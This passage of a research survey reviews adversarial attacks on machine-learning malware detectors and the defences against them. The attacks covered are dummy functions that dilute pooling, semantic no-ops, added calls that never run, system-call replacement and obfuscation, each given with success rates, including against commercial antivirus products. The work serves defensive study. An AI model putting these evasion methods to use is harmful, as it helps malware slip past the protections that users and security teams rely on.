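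Their attack, MalGuise, adds semantic no-ops and splits blocks of code, which changes the nodes and edges of the control-flow graph. The researchers also tried each alteration separately. The table shows the attack success rates at the same 0.1% false positive rate.

| Alteration | MalConv (raw bytes) | MalGraph (both graphs) | Magic (control-flow graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops only | 79.9% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
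| Splitting blocks only | 1.9% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Both | 97.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |

No-ops alone evaded the byte detector most of the time but almost never evaded the graph detectors, which strongly supports the argument for graph features. But that argument holds only while the attacker doesn't change the graph's structure. Adding no-ops and splitting blocks together worked far better than either did alone, probably because splitting a block creates new nodes and the no-ops let the attacker choose what those nodes contain.

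The attacker in these tests could see the detectors' scores, but when it could see only their verdicts, MalGuise still succeeded more than 96% of the time against both graph detectors. More than 98% of the successful files had at most four altered blocks. Ling and colleagues also ran a tenth of the successful files in a sandbox and compared their API calls with those of the originals. For over 91% of the files they ran, the difference was within the range they had found when running the same malware twice.

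Rewriting the contents of functions can also defeat a graph model without changing the edges. Tran and colleagues had a language model rewrite every function in 100 Android malware samples from their test set. One of their classifiers, which identifies a sample's malware family, was about 95% accurate on ordinary test samples but 34% accurate on the rewritten ones. Training it on graphs that another language model had partly rewritten raised this to 44%, although a gain of ten samples in 100 is uncertain. The researchers did not run the rewritten code, and the test did not measure detection. Still, the result suggests that this model relied heavily on node contents, so the unchanged structure gave it little protection.

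### How added functions outweigh the original code

Average pooling has a weakness that is easy to calculate. Suppose a program has n functions, and m is the mean of one of their numbers just before pooling. An attacker adds k functions for which the mean is d. The pooled number is then

(nm + kd) / (n + k)

With n = 1,000 original functions and k = 3,000 added ones, the pooled number equals 0.25m + 0.75d, so the original code has only a quarter of the weight. If m = 0.8 and d = 0, the pooled number falls from 0.8 to 0.2, although every original function is still in the program. Adding 10 functions would lower it only to 0.79.

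Opcode frequencies suffer from the same kind of dilution. The formula also shows what limits the attacker: a large program needs more added functions than a small one, and they have an effect only if their numbers differ from those of the original code. (In a real network m can change a little too, because the functions that call the added ones have new neighbours.)

*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds dummy functions to Windows malware. The program actually calls these functions, so both its control-flow graph and its function call graph gain nodes and edges. The researchers tested the attack on unpacked malware collected in 2025. Two of the three target detectors were the versions of MalConv and MalGraph that Ling and colleagues had used. The *PhantomCall* researchers trained the third, SAFE+GNN, on 16,000 programs. It uses only the function call graph, represents each function's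 instructions as 100 numbers, and pools by averaging.

The table compares the success rates of MalGuise and the best variant of the new attack. The attacker could see scores in both cases. The last column shows how much success the new attack lost when it altered the code in the same way but added no functions. (For MalConv and MalGraph, the researchers measured this loss on a variant that was slightly less successful than the best one.)

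| Detector | False positive rate | MalGuise | Attack with dummy functions | Loss without the functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| MalConv | 1% | 97.05% | 99.45% | 1.0 points |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 91.09% | 96.81% | 7.4 points |
| MalGraph | 1% | 82.16% | 96.94% | 10.2 points |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 1.90% | 97.40% | 96.5 points |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 0.90% | 85.00% | 84.9 points |

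At the 0.1% rate, the attack on SAFE+GNN succeeded 97.4% of the time with added functions and 0.9% of the time without them. MalGuise also failed against this detector, because it changes blocks inside functions without changing the function call graph. Testing SAFE+GNN only against MalGuise would have made it look extremely robust.

The loss was much smaller for MalGraph, which also uses control-flow graphs, and most of the attack's success against it came from changes inside functions. The fall from 97.4% to 0.9% was for a detector that depends entirely on the function call graph, so it doesn't apply to graph detectors in general.

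As the formula predicts, the attack on SAFE+GNN needed many added functions. At a 1% false positive rate, it succeeded 3.8% of the time when it added only a few functions at each altered place in the code, and about 84% of the time when it added thousands. The files that evaded SAFE+GNN grew by a median of 16.5% at that rate, and by 5.0% at the looser threshold for a 0.1% rate. Files that evaded MalConv or MalGraph grew by less than half a percent.

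Other kinds of pooling do not necessarily solve the problem. MalGraph takes the largest value of each number instead of the average. Added functions can't lower a maximum, but they can raise it, and a higher value may push the last layers of the network toward a harmless verdict. The researchers measured the overall size of the list of numbers that each network produces just before its verdict. Altering the malware reduced this size from 4.4 to 0.4 in SAFE+GNN but raised it from 81 to 191 in MalGraph. In MalGraph, the altered files ended up farther from harmless programs than the original malware had been, probably in a region that the training data barely covered.

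The researchers used a sandbox to run 1,706 altered malware files that had evaded detection. Between 86% and 97% kept their original behaviour, depending on the detector and threshold, but the success rates in the table include the files that did not. For SAFE+GNN at a 1% false positive rate, 85.0% of the malware evaded detection and about 97% of the tested files kept their behaviour, which suggests a true success rate of about 82%. The same calculation gives 86% to 91% for the other five cases.

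### Results against antivirus products

Ling and colleagues also tested MalGuise against five antivirus products, using 1,000 malware samples. It evaded Kaspersky with 11.29% of them, the open-source scanner ClamAV with 31.94%, Comodo with 36.00%, McAfee with 48.81% and Microsoft Defender ATP with 70.63%. A tuned version did slightly better against every product, reaching 74.97% against Microsoft's.

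These rates are high enough to worry the companies, but most are far below the rates for research detectors. They are also weak evidence of whether the products use graphs, because MalGuise changes a file's bytes as well as its graph and could have evaded the products by breaking a byte signature.

*PhantomCall* reports April 2026 scans of 5,029 files altered by its own attack and another 5,029 altered by MalGuise. Bitdefender, Norton and Microsoft Defender each missed between 14% and 18% of each set. The researchers think these products relied on evidence that neither attack had changed, such as imports and text strings. ClamAV, which the paper describes as using only signatures, missed about 75% of each set.

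MalGuise's success rates against Microsoft Defender, 75% in the first test and 16% two years later, can't be compared directly because the two teams used different malware and different versions of Defender. The 2026 files were also made to evade MalConv and MalGraph rather than the antivirus products, whereas Ling and colleagues seem to have run their attack against each product directly. The 2026 report gives no detection rates for the unaltered files, so ClamAV may have missed some of them even before they were changed.

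### Retraining, clean-up and fixed rules

Both teams tried adversarial training. Ling and colleagues retrained their detectors from scratch on data that included altered malware. MalGuise's success rate fell from over 97% to 50.7% for MalConv, 55.3% for MalGraph and 83.1% for Magic, while detection of unaltered malware stayed about the same.

*PhantomCall* briefly fine-tuned each existing detector on 300 altered malware files and 300 harmless ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 81.0% for MalConv, from 97.1% to 82.7% for MalGraph, and from 85.0% to 26.3% for SAFE+GNN. The large improvement for SAFE+GNN may be due more to the training data than to its features. Its original training data was available, but that of the other two detectors was not, and they became unstable when trained harder. Full retraining might therefore help MalConv and MalGraph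 more than these figures suggest.

A defender can also clean up a program before measuring it. Ling and colleagues used an existing tool that removes useless code and simplifies the control-flow graph. The MalGuise attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.3% against MalGraph, from 99.3% to 93.9% against Magic and from 97.8% to 74.6% against MalConv. The attack would have had almost no effect if the tool had recognised every semantic no-op and undone every split, so these results show how much such tools miss in practice.

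The simplest defence is a fixed rule that looks for traces of the attack. The table shows how well several rules recognised malware with added dummy functions, and how many of 6,867 harmless programs they flagged. In the third column, the attacker has also made the dummy functions call one another.

| Rule | Altered malware caught | Caught if dummy functions call one another | Harmless programs flagged |
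|---|---|---|---|
| Code outside the usual part of the file | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Code there, and no function in it calls another | 99.9% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Unusually large file | 25.0% | 24.1% | 11.3% |
| Any of the above | 100% | 100% | 17.4% |

A false positive rate of 9.5% is far too high for everyday use. The rule about functions that call nothing looks excellent only if the attacker leaves those functions unlinked.

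But at a 1% false positive rate, linking the functions also reduced the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 50.7% against SAFE+GNN and from 94.3% to 88.8% against MalGraph, perhaps because the linked functions form a cluster that the network can recognise. The rule could therefore be useful alongside a graph detector, even though an attacker can get around it. The benefit would be small at the looser threshold, where linking lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points against either detector.

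Rules did no better against MalGuise. One rule detected 96.9% of the altered files but also flagged 52.2% of harmless programs. Combining it with another rule reduced the false-alarm rate to 2.95%, but the pair detected only 67.8% of the altered files.

### Android call graphs and calls that never run

Attacks on function call graphs began earlier on Android, where programs are easier to modify. Several Android detectors simplify the graph before using it. MaMaDroid, for example, groups functions by package or by broader families of packages. It calculates how often calls from one group lead to each of the others and gives these proportions to an ordinary classifier.

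*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on 32 versions of three detection methods, including MaMaDroid. The attack added calls between functions already in the app and placed them where they would never run. The attacker could see only the detector's verdicts and did not know how it grouped functions. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on average, with 100 malicious apps for each version. It increased the number of calls in the graph by between 1.2% and 20.5%. The researchers ran 50 of the altered apps, found that they behaved like the originals, and confirmed from logs that none of the added calls ran.

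*Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024), a comparison of Android detectors, concludes that abstract graph features make malicious behaviour harder to obscure, which is some reason to expect simplified graphs to resist evasion better. However, the results of Li and colleagues offer little support for grouping functions more broadly. On average, their attack had to add 7.1% more calls to evade the versions of MaMaDroid and a similar detector with the broadest groups, 10.3% for those with medium groups and 7.9% for those with the narrowest.

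Changing how the network learns may be more promising. *MASKDROID* (2024) describes a detector that learns to reconstruct a whole graph from a small part of its nodes, so it does not depend too much on any one part. The paper reports that this training made the detector more robust than several others to harmless edges added to the graph.

The Android attack success rates may be too high. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that existing attacks on real Android apps were largely ineffective in its own tests, despite earlier claims.

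### Ignoring code that cannot be reached

If added calls never run, a detector could try to leave them out. *BINCTX* (Liu, Yang and Xiao, 2025) does this in one part of an Android classifier. The classifier builds a call graph from the app's entry points, where Android can start running the app's code, and counts the paths from there to common outside libraries, such as those for advertising and payments. An added function that no path reaches does not affect these counts.

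BinCtx has two other parts. One turns all of the app's code, including unreachable code, into an image, and the other uses permissions, network addresses and similar information. The image contributes most to accuracy. When the researchers shuffled one type of information at a time, accuracy fell by 0.58 for the image, 0.24 for the library counts and 0.09 for the rest.

On apps that earlier researchers had altered with dead code and other changes, BinCtx reached an F-measure of 77.2%, compared with 59.6% for the best competing system and about 44% for two that used only images. BinCtx also beat the best competitor on ordinary apps, 94.7% to 82.4%, so much of its advantage on altered apps came from being a better classifier overall. Its score fell by about 18 points on the altered apps, and the competitor's fell by about 23. The researchers had not designed these changes to fool BinCtx, and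 the test covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the library counts contributed.

Leaving out unreachable code works only if static analysis can tell that the code is unreachable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their graph can include paths the app never takes. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided plainly unreachable code, so such a filter would probably keep many of the calls they added.

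Dummy functions that run are even harder to filter out, because the program reaches them from an entry point. A perfect filter for unreachable code would keep them. To remove them, a detector would have to recognise that they have no effect on the rest of the program, which is the same problem as recognising a semantic no-op. BinCtx might still ignore some of them because it counts only paths to certain libraries, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

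### Replacing parts of a system-call graph

System-call dependence graphs handle one kind of dummy code that executes quite well. A dummy call that neither takes data from other calls nor passes data to them has no edges, so the analyst can delete it and keep the rest of the graph. This would remove many of the dummy calls that mislead detectors based on plain call sequences.

An attacker therefore has to change the connected part of the graph. In *Impeding Behavior-based Malware Analysis via Replacement Attacks to Malware Specifications*, Ming, Xin and colleagues did this by replacing groups of calls with different groups that had the same effect, and by adding redundant calls through which the program's real data had to pass. They chose the changes after studying graphs and behaviour profiles from more than 5,200 malware samples, so that the new connections would look ordinary.

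The researchers altered eight malware programs, all trojans and worms, for which they had the source code. They measured the distance between an original graph G₁ and an altered graph G₂ as

d = 1 − |C| / max(|G₁|, |G₂|)

where C is the largest part that the two graphs have in common and the vertical bars stand for the number of nodes. If two graphs of 100 nodes share a part with 70 nodes, the distance is 0.3. Earlier researchers had treated programs above that distance as different malware.

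When the attack replaced 30% of the system calls, the altered programs were an average distance of 0.74 from their originals, almost as far as unrelated malware families were from each other (0.78). Adding random calls at the same rate had much less effect, which confirms that the graph resists simple dummy calls.

The researchers then tested a clustering system, which sorts malware into groups so that analysts do not have to examine every new variant. They gave it 30 variants of each of the eight programs.

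| Share of system calls replaced | Groups found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 12 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 35 | 0.483 |
| 30% | 110 | 0.121 |

Recall here is the share of variants that ended up in the largest group for their family. With 30% of the calls replaced, the system split 240 variants of eight programs into 110 groups of about two each. An analyst would have to examine many of the same programs repeatedly.

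The experiment tested grouping, not detection, and included no harmless programs. A worm that no longer resembles its relatives may still look malicious. The attack also requires the source code, and replacing 30% of the calls in five ordinary test programs made them take about a third longer to run.

Ming and colleagues suggest following the data more closely to find calls that pass it on unchanged. This could expose redundant calls but not equivalent replacements. To handle replacements, a defender could convert every known way of doing something, such as copying a file, into one standard form before comparing graphs. Researchers had already built a similar system, but they had to write its rules by hand and tested it on only seven malware samples. Ming and colleagues expect such standard forms to blur the differences between variants of the same malware, but a detector only has to separate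 malware from harmless programs, and they think the forms could still allow that.

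## What ordinary obfuscation and packing do to each kind of feature

Rosenberg's dummy calls and Ling's graph changes worked because the researchers chose them to fool a detector. In ordinary obfuscation, a malware author, or an honest developer protecting an app from being copied, runs a standard tool that renames functions, encrypts text or packs the program, without checking how this affects any detector. Many researchers have tested their detectors only against ordinary obfuscation.

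### Ordinary obfuscation and targeted attacks

A detector can withstand ordinary obfuscation and still be easy to evade, because an attacker can search for a version that works. Suppose each altered version of a program has an independent 5% chance of evading a detector. If an attacker makes 100 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

*Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* reports tests of both kinds on the same detectors. The researchers rebuilt 12 detectors, trained them on unaltered apps, and tested them on 1,303 apps obfuscated by renaming, encrypting resources, modifying code or adding reflection. Two of the detectors, Xmal and RAMDA, check whether an app contains API calls that their designers picked by hand. Most of these are system functions, which the obfuscation hardly touched. Xmal's F-measure was 0.727 before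 obfuscation and after every technique, and RAMDA's stayed at 0.635.

Random feature changes evaded Xmal 14.2% of the time and RAMDA 30.0% of the time. Targeted changes, chosen using a substitute model, raised those rates to 100% and 93.1%. Both attacks altered feature vectors rather than apps, but followed rules meant to keep the changes possible in a working app.

A detector whose score stays constant under obfuscation can be less accurate than one whose score drops. HinDroid, which uses the relations between API calls, scored a little lower under some techniques, but its worst score (0.735) was higher than Xmal's constant 0.727.

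A detector that resists a targeted attack may still fail against ordinary obfuscation. Many targeted attacks only add content, so a detector can resist them by ignoring additions. Encryption and packing instead hide existing content, which may include the features the detector relies on.

### Seven feature families under five techniques

The most detailed comparison of features comes from Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025), in *Light up that Droid!* They ran three open-source tools on Android apps that showed no sign of obfuscation, producing more than 95,000 altered versions. The tools applied five techniques, one at a time: renaming, junk code with reordering, call indirection (which routes a call through extra functions), reflection, and encryption of text and files. The junk code included jumps that run and branches that never run. The researchers altered harmless apps as well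 as malware.

They trained a separate random forest on each of seven families of static features, using 2,556 unaltered apps. In the table, "features unchanged" is the average overlap between an app's features before and after obfuscation, and "verdicts unchanged" is the same measure for the forest's verdicts. A value of 1 means nothing changed.

| Feature family | Malware caught, unaltered apps | Harmless apps flagged, unaltered apps | Features unchanged | Verdicts unchanged |
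|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 86.7% | 15.6% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| App components | 80.8% | 15.7% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| API calls found in code | 92.8% | 8.1% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Text strings | 90.7% | 8.2% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Opcode pairs | 88.4% | 25.2% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Specialised features | 76.8% | 14.3% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| File sizes and types | 26.5% | 19.7% | 0.91 | 0.20 |

(The published average for opcode verdicts is 0.83, but the 13 individual results average 0.78.)

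Junk code and reordering did by far the most damage to verdicts based on opcodes. The overlap of those verdicts fell to between 0.09 and 0.45, depending on the tool, while no verdict based on permissions, components, API calls or strings changed. This is good evidence that added instructions affect opcodes far more than API calls, because nobody designed the alterations to fool either. The comparison of 12 detectors gives similar evidence, as modifying the code reduced the F-measures of two neural networks that read an app's raw code from 0.750 to 0.175 and from 0.692 to 0.297.

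Encryption did similar damage to strings, with overlaps of 0.08 and 0.30 for the two tools that could apply it. API calls were most vulnerable to reflection, but the effect depended heavily on the tool. One tool hid every call on a long list and reduced the overlap to 0.31. The other two hid calls more selectively and left it at 0.95 or higher. A claim that a feature "survives reflection" may therefore hold for only one tool.

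The specialised features did surprisingly badly. They included data flows, resolved reflective calls and other properties that earlier designers had proposed as resistant to obfuscation. The researchers limited extraction to 15 minutes per app, which may have made these features look somewhat worse.

The table also shows that counting changed features is a poor way to judge robustness. Call indirection changed between 28% and 51% of the API features without altering a single verdict. The tools had given the extra functions names that the forest had never seen, so it ignored them. File sizes and types mostly stayed the same, yet the verdicts based on them were unstable. (Those verdicts were little better than guesses to begin with.)

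### A detector built from the survivors

Molina-Coronado and colleagues then combined permissions, API calls and strings in one random forest, again trained only on unaltered apps. They compared it with a random forest that used only API calls, with DREBIN, and with RevealDroid, a detector designed to resist obfuscation.

| Detector | Malware caught, unaltered | Malware caught, obfuscated | Harmless flagged, unaltered | Harmless flagged, obfuscated |
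|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, API calls and strings | 92.0% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| API calls only | 92.8% | 85.8% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| DREBIN | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% | 83.2% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

The new detector did best on obfuscated apps, although its advantage over DREBIN was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms. RevealDroid's detection rate fell the least, but it had been the lowest before obfuscation. Adding component and opcode features to the new detector did not improve it.

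These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose which feature families to combine using results from the same test apps. A false positive rate of 4.4% is far too high for everyday use. The tests did not combine techniques or include packing. Some altered apps may not have worked, since the tools sometimes changed system library code that came with an app.

### DroidSieve and RevealDroid

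The new detector keeps strings even though encryption makes them nearly useless. Whether to keep such fragile features is an old disagreement among designers.

Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues (2017) built *DroidSieve*, a detector that uses API calls and other features that obfuscation can hide, along with permissions, properties of the files inside an app, and traces that obfuscation leaves behind. They argued that API calls are too useful against ordinary malware to give up, and that the detector can rely on other features when obfuscation hides the calls. In their collection of 1,260 malicious apps, 20.79% visibly used Android's text-message functions, but none of the obfuscated versions visibly did.

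RevealDroid, the detector presented in *Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification of Android Malware* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016), counts calls to Android functions, calls made through reflection, and calls from the app's compiled libraries to outside code. It leaves out component names because renaming changes them. It also leaves out intent actions, which are text labels for events such as the phone starting up, because encryption can hide them. In earlier tests, detectors that used these labels missed up to 27% of encrypted malware.

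The two positions are closer than they look. Garcia and colleagues rated permissions as resistant to obfuscation but rejected them because they added too little accuracy. RevealDroid also counts reflective calls whose targets it cannot identify, which are a trace of obfuscation.

Both teams compared their detectors with DREBIN's features, which performed far worse on obfuscated malware. A classifier trained on the original 1,260 malicious apps using those features caught none of the obfuscated versions, while DroidSieve caught 92.38%. In RevealDroid's test, a classifier using three kinds of DREBIN feature (network addresses and two types of permission feature) caught 99% of unaltered malware but none of the obfuscated malware, while RevealDroid caught 95% of the obfuscated malware.

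This result differs sharply from DREBIN's 87.6% in the 2025 study, which applied one technique at a time and used DREBIN's wider set of features. Garcia and colleagues combined techniques wherever the app could still be installed. A detector may withstand each technique alone because it can use other evidence, but fail when several techniques together hide all of that evidence.

In the 2025 study, adding strings and permissions to API calls raised detection of obfuscated malware by about three percentage points, which supports keeping some fragile features. The study did not test DroidSieve, so whether DroidSieve also benefits from keeping them remains unsettled.

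### When the detector learns to recognise obfuscation

Many of these studies obfuscated only the malware, which can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 malicious apps, all obfuscated, and 1,000 harmless apps, none obfuscated. A detector could score 100% on this set, and on a test set made the same way, by flagging every obfuscated app. But Niroshan's team classified about 66% of Google Play apps from 2023 as obfuscated, so the same rule would flag about two thirds of the harmless apps there.

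DroidSieve's results may partly reflect this problem. The table shows the share of malware it caught when trained on each version of the 1,260 malicious apps.

| Malware used for training | Original malware caught | Obfuscated malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.02% | 92.38% |
| Obfuscated | 96.11% | 99.02% |

DroidSieve raised no false alarms on the harmless apps in these tests, but the researchers had not obfuscated those apps. When DroidSieve was trained on obfuscated malware, its most important feature was whether the app was signed with a certificate less than a day old. This feature's importance was 0.181, compared with 0.067 for the next feature. With the original malware, it had been only 0.012.

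Suarez-Tangil and colleagues interpret a new certificate as a sign that a malware author repackaged someone else's app with an automatic tool. A simpler explanation is that whoever created the obfuscated collection probably had to sign every app, because Android will not install an altered app unless someone signs it again. The detector may have learned to recognise that process. It can't have relied on reflection alone, because 74% of the harmless apps used reflection too.

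The 92.38% result avoids the problem in training, since the training malware was not obfuscated. But the obfuscated test apps were altered versions of the same 1,260 programs, so the detector had been trained on another version of every malicious program it had to detect. That is easier than recognising new, obfuscated malware.

Obfuscating only the malware in the test set also causes a problem, because the test then measures how many obfuscated malicious apps the detector misses, but not how many obfuscated harmless apps it flags. RevealDroid's original test had this problem. (RevealDroid flagged 28% of the harmless apps, compared with 12% in the test without obfuscation. Obfuscation can't have caused the difference, because the harmless apps were unaltered, but the much smaller share of harmless apps in the training set may have.) Molina-Coronado and colleagues obfuscated harmless apps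 too, and RevealDroid's false positive rate hardly changed.

They also warn against using one obfuscation tool for malware and another for harmless apps, because a model can learn to tell the tools apart. Collecting the two groups in different years can cause a similar problem, since the API calls that apps use change over time.

Training on obfuscated samples can still be useful. The safest approach is to apply the same tools to both malicious and harmless apps, so that obfuscation alone does not indicate whether an app is malicious.

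Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DWFS-Obfuscation*, use obfuscated samples to choose features as well. They start with 747 opcodes, API calls and permissions and give each feature f a score

S(f) = w₁ I(f) − w₂ ΔI(f)

Here I(f) is the feature's importance in a random forest trained on unaltered malware, and ΔI(f) is the average change in its importance when the forest is trained on obfuscated versions instead. This average gives more weight to obfuscation techniques that reduce accuracy more. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the score depends on importance and on stability. A feature that is useful only before obfuscation therefore scores lower.

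Wei and colleagues combined the chosen features with part of the function call graph and sorted malware into eight families. The F-measure fell slightly, from 95.56% on unaltered malware to 92.28% on obfuscated versions. The task included no harmless apps, so the results don't measure false alarms.

### Call graphs under ordinary obfuscation

Call indirection changes a function call graph by replacing one edge with a chain of edges. Even so, Ikram, Beaume and Kaafar (2019) claimed in *DaDiDroid* that call graphs can make a detector resistant to obfuscation. Their detector puts functions into 12 broad groups, such as "android", "java" and "self-defined". It describes the graph of calls between groups with 23 measures, including its density and the average distance between nodes.

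MaMaDroid relies on the proportions of calls between groups of functions, which call indirection can distort. Suppose an app's own code makes 100 calls, 60 of them to Android functions. If each of those 60 calls goes through an extra function, the app's code makes 160 calls, and the share that goes to Android functions falls from 60% to 37.5%, even though the app still uses Android in the same way.

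The table shows the share of obfuscated malware that each detector caught.

| Obfuscation | DaDiDroid | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Call indirection | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| String encoding and encryption | 79.5% | 13.7% |
| Renaming | 77.1% | 65.2% |
| Packing | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Samples from all four groups | 82.7% | 27.1% |

DaDiDroid clearly did better than MaMaDroid, although its false positive rate on the samples from all four groups was higher, at 4.5% against 3.5%. But in the tests of call indirection and string encryption, the malware dated from 2012 to 2014 and the harmless apps from 2017, and only the malware was obfuscated. Some of the apparent robustness could come from differences between old and new apps.

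Other results for call graphs vary widely. Garcia and colleagues found that Adagio, a detector based on function call graphs, caught 98% of unaltered malware but only 54% of obfuscated malware, which they attribute to call indirection. In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, modifying the code reduced MaMaDroid's F-measure from 0.653 to 0.150, but the scores of two other call-graph detectors, MalScan and HomDroid, hardly changed under any of the four techniques. Whether a call graph withstands ordinary obfuscation seems to depend mostly on how the detector converts it into numbers.

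### Packed and encrypted programs

Packing should be the hardest case for static features. The best-known Windows study of packing is *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2020). According to Molina-Coronado and colleagues, it concluded that learned detectors misclassify packed programs because the static features that remain after packing contain too little information.

DaDiDroid's 98.4% on packed apps seems to contradict this, but Ikram and colleagues also trained their detector on packed apps, both malicious and harmless. MaMaDroid did equally well. Static analysis examines mainly the wrapper of a packed app, so neither detector can have learned much from the hidden code. Malware authors and honest developers may simply have used different packers, which would let the detectors identify malware by its wrapper. A detector that relied on this would fail as soon as malware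 authors switched to a packer that honest developers use.

A more recent paper, *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025), describes a way to keep detectors up to date without labeling new files by hand. Li and Bertino trained their models on unobfuscated Windows malware and tested them on packed malware, which a tool had encrypted and given a routine to decrypt it at run time. Accuracy fell by only about 1% to 3.5%. The loss was largest for a model that used control-flow graphs and smallest for one that turned each file's bytes into an image.

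This result doesn't show that static features let the models recognise the malware inside the encrypted files. The control-flow graph of an encrypted file mostly describes the decryption routine, and the models may have flagged files just for being encrypted. Li and Bertino describe encrypting only the malware, so the test can't rule this out.

Other findings also suggest that detectors react to packing itself. Ceschin's team saw their detector become more confident that a program was malware after they packed it, and *PhantomCall* reports that common packers seldom evaded two learned detectors. If this explanation is right, packing is a poor way to evade detectors, but honest developers who pack their programs will face more false alarms.

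Dynamic analysis should avoid much of this trouble. Molina-Coronado and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bacci and colleagues in which obfuscation weakened a static Android detector but not a dynamic one.

### Feature families compared

No family of static features withstood every technique, but the families have different weak points, which is a good reason to combine them. The numbers in the table below show how much the verdicts before and after obfuscation overlapped in the 2025 Android study, averaged over the tools. "No test" means none of the studies above gives a separate result.

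| Feature | Renaming | Junk code and reordering | Call indirection | Reflection | Encryption of text and files | Packing or encryption of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | No test |
| App components | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No test |
| API calls found in code | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | No test |
| Text strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | No test |
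| Opcode pairs | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | No test |
| Function call graphs | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | High detection, but only after training on packed apps |
| Control-flow graphs | No test | No test | No test | No test | No test | Small loss, perhaps because encryption looked suspicious |
| Bytes as an image | No test | No test | No test | No test | No test | Very small loss, with the same doubt |
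| API calls recorded at run time | No test | No test | No test | No test | No test | No test |

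## Defences that change the detector

Besides choosing better features, designers can change how a detector uses them. A detector can clean up a program before measuring its features, count features only as evidence of malware, train on altered malware, or classify many incomplete copies of a file and take a vote.

### Removing dummy code before measuring

Normalisation rewrites a program into a simpler standard form before the detector extracts features. Deleting an added no-op, for example, restores the original opcode frequencies and n-grams. A perfect normaliser would give every altered version of a program the same features, so adding dummy code would be useless. The designer has to normalise the training files as well, because harmless programs contain no-ops too.

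However, no tool can recognise all dead code, and semantic no-ops are also hard to spot. The MalGuise attack still succeeded most of the time after the clean-up that Ling and colleagues tried.

On Android, an easy but partial version of this defence is to ignore methods that nothing calls, much as one part of BinCtx does. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, point out that the attacker would then have to change code that runs, which is riskier because Android checks apps as they run and may close one that contains a mistake.

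But Demontis and colleagues note that reflection destroys the call graph. If malware reaches its harmful code only through reflection, a detector that skips unreachable methods could discard that code. To be safe, the detector would have to keep any method that a reflective call might reach, which would leave much of the dead code in.

A detector can also leave the dummy code in place and look for patterns that it doesn't disturb. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues argued that ordinary signatures fail because they describe the form of instructions and ignore their meaning. In a talk on the work, Christodorescu (2005) gave the example of a program that opens a network connection and sends "EHLO", the greeting used between mail servers. The signature lists three calls (create a connection, connect, send), with placeholders for the data they use,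 and specifies how the data must be related. The text sent must be "EHLO", but the program may store it under any name. Instructions in between that don't change this data should not affect the match.

*Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* reports that the detector recognised variants of malware, resisted common obfuscations and added relatively little running time. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2008) makes the weaker claim that it handles some of the common obfuscations. A variant that does the same job with a different sequence of calls would not match. The detector also has to work out the values in the program, and Moser's team showed in 2007 that an attacker can hide those. The 2005 talk raised the question of where the signatures would come from, which is easier to resolve with a learned detector.

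### Models that give no credit for harmless features

Added code can outweigh malicious evidence only if the model treats some features as signs that a program is harmless. A monotonic model does not. Its score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues prove that this makes a detector robust if the features behave in the same way. Write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′. The two conditions are

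P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′)

v ≤ v′ implies f(v) ≤ f(v′)

If an attacker's alterations can raise features but never lower one, and the detector's score f can't fall when features rise, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) for any program P and its altered version P′. A program that the detector flags therefore stays flagged after any alteration the attacker can make.

A small linear model illustrates the benefit and drawback of removing negative weights. Suppose a detector adds 2 points if a program imports an encryption function, adds 1 point if it imports a function that lists folders, and subtracts 1.5 points if it contains a printing library. The detector flags any program that scores at least 2. The last column shows the result of replacing the negative weight with 0.

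| Program | With the negative weight | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware with both imports | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
| The same, with an added printing library | 1.5, missed | 3, flagged |
| The same, with the encryption import hidden instead | 1, missed | 1, missed |
| Harmless office program with all three features | 1.5, passed | 3, wrongly flagged |

Removing the negative weight stops the attacker from evading detection by adding the library, but it doesn't help when the attacker hides an import, and it causes a false alarm. A designer would retrain the model with negative weights disallowed instead of just deleting one, but would still have to trade resistance to added libraries against false alarms.

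Two 2018 papers applied this idea to neural networks. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) first barred negative weights, which made the network fully resistant to an attack that only added features, and then loosened the restriction to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) concludes that attackers can fool such a network only by removing malicious features, and considers this the desired outcome for malware detection.

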